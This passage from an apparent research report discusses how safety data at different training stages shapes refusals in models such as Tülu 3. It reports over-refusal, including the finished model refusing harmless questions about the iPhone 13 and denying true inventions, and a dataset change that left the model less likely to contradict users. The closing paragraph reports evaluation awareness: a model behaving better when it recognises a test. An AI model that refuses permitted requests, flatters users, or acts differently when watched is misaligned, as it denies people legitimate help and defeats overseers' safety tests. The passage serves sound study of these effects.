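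Adding safety data at a later stage might prevent this decline. Lambert and colleagues tried adding prompts that a model should refuse to one preference mix, but its overall average was about a point lower than their best mix's. The two mixes differed in other ways, so the extra prompts may not have caused the lower score. Nguyen and colleagues got fewer harmful answers from preference optimisation than from ordinary SFT, but they used different prompts for each. The fairest test would be to give a model the same safety data at different stages, which neither group did.

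There are reasons to include safety data in both SFT and the later stages. If SFT contains no refusals, preference optimisation starts from a model that seldom refuses, so there are few refusals to reward. If the later stages contain no safety data, their rewards do nothing to preserve the refusals the model has learned, and the KL penalty only slows their loss. Developers therefore probably need some safety examples in every stage that could change how the model handles harmful requests.

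A dataset can correct one kind of excessive caution and cause another. Lambert and colleagues found that harmless but alarming-looking prompts, some of them from a dataset called CoCoNot, helped prevent over-refusal. But CoCoNot also contains the examples that taught Tülu 3 to deny true inventions, and Murray and colleagues found that removing the whole dataset made the model less likely to contradict users.

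The same thing happens with individual topics. The Tülu 3 data contains several examples that decline to give technical details of the iPhone 13. The finished model refuses a range of harmless questions about that phone, which had been on sale for about two years when the base model's training data ended. The examples were meant to teach the model to withhold confidential information, but it seems to have learned to refuse when a question names the product.

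Further fine-tuning after release can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals, even when the data is harmless. This loss is more specific than the general forgetting that Harmon and colleagues measured, and a test of knowledge or mathematics would not reveal it.

Later training can also make safety tests harder to interpret. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that reinforcement learning focused on capabilities had increased signs that a model recognises it is being tested, known as evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use, so its safety score could stay the same or improve during later training while its behaviour with real users gets worse.
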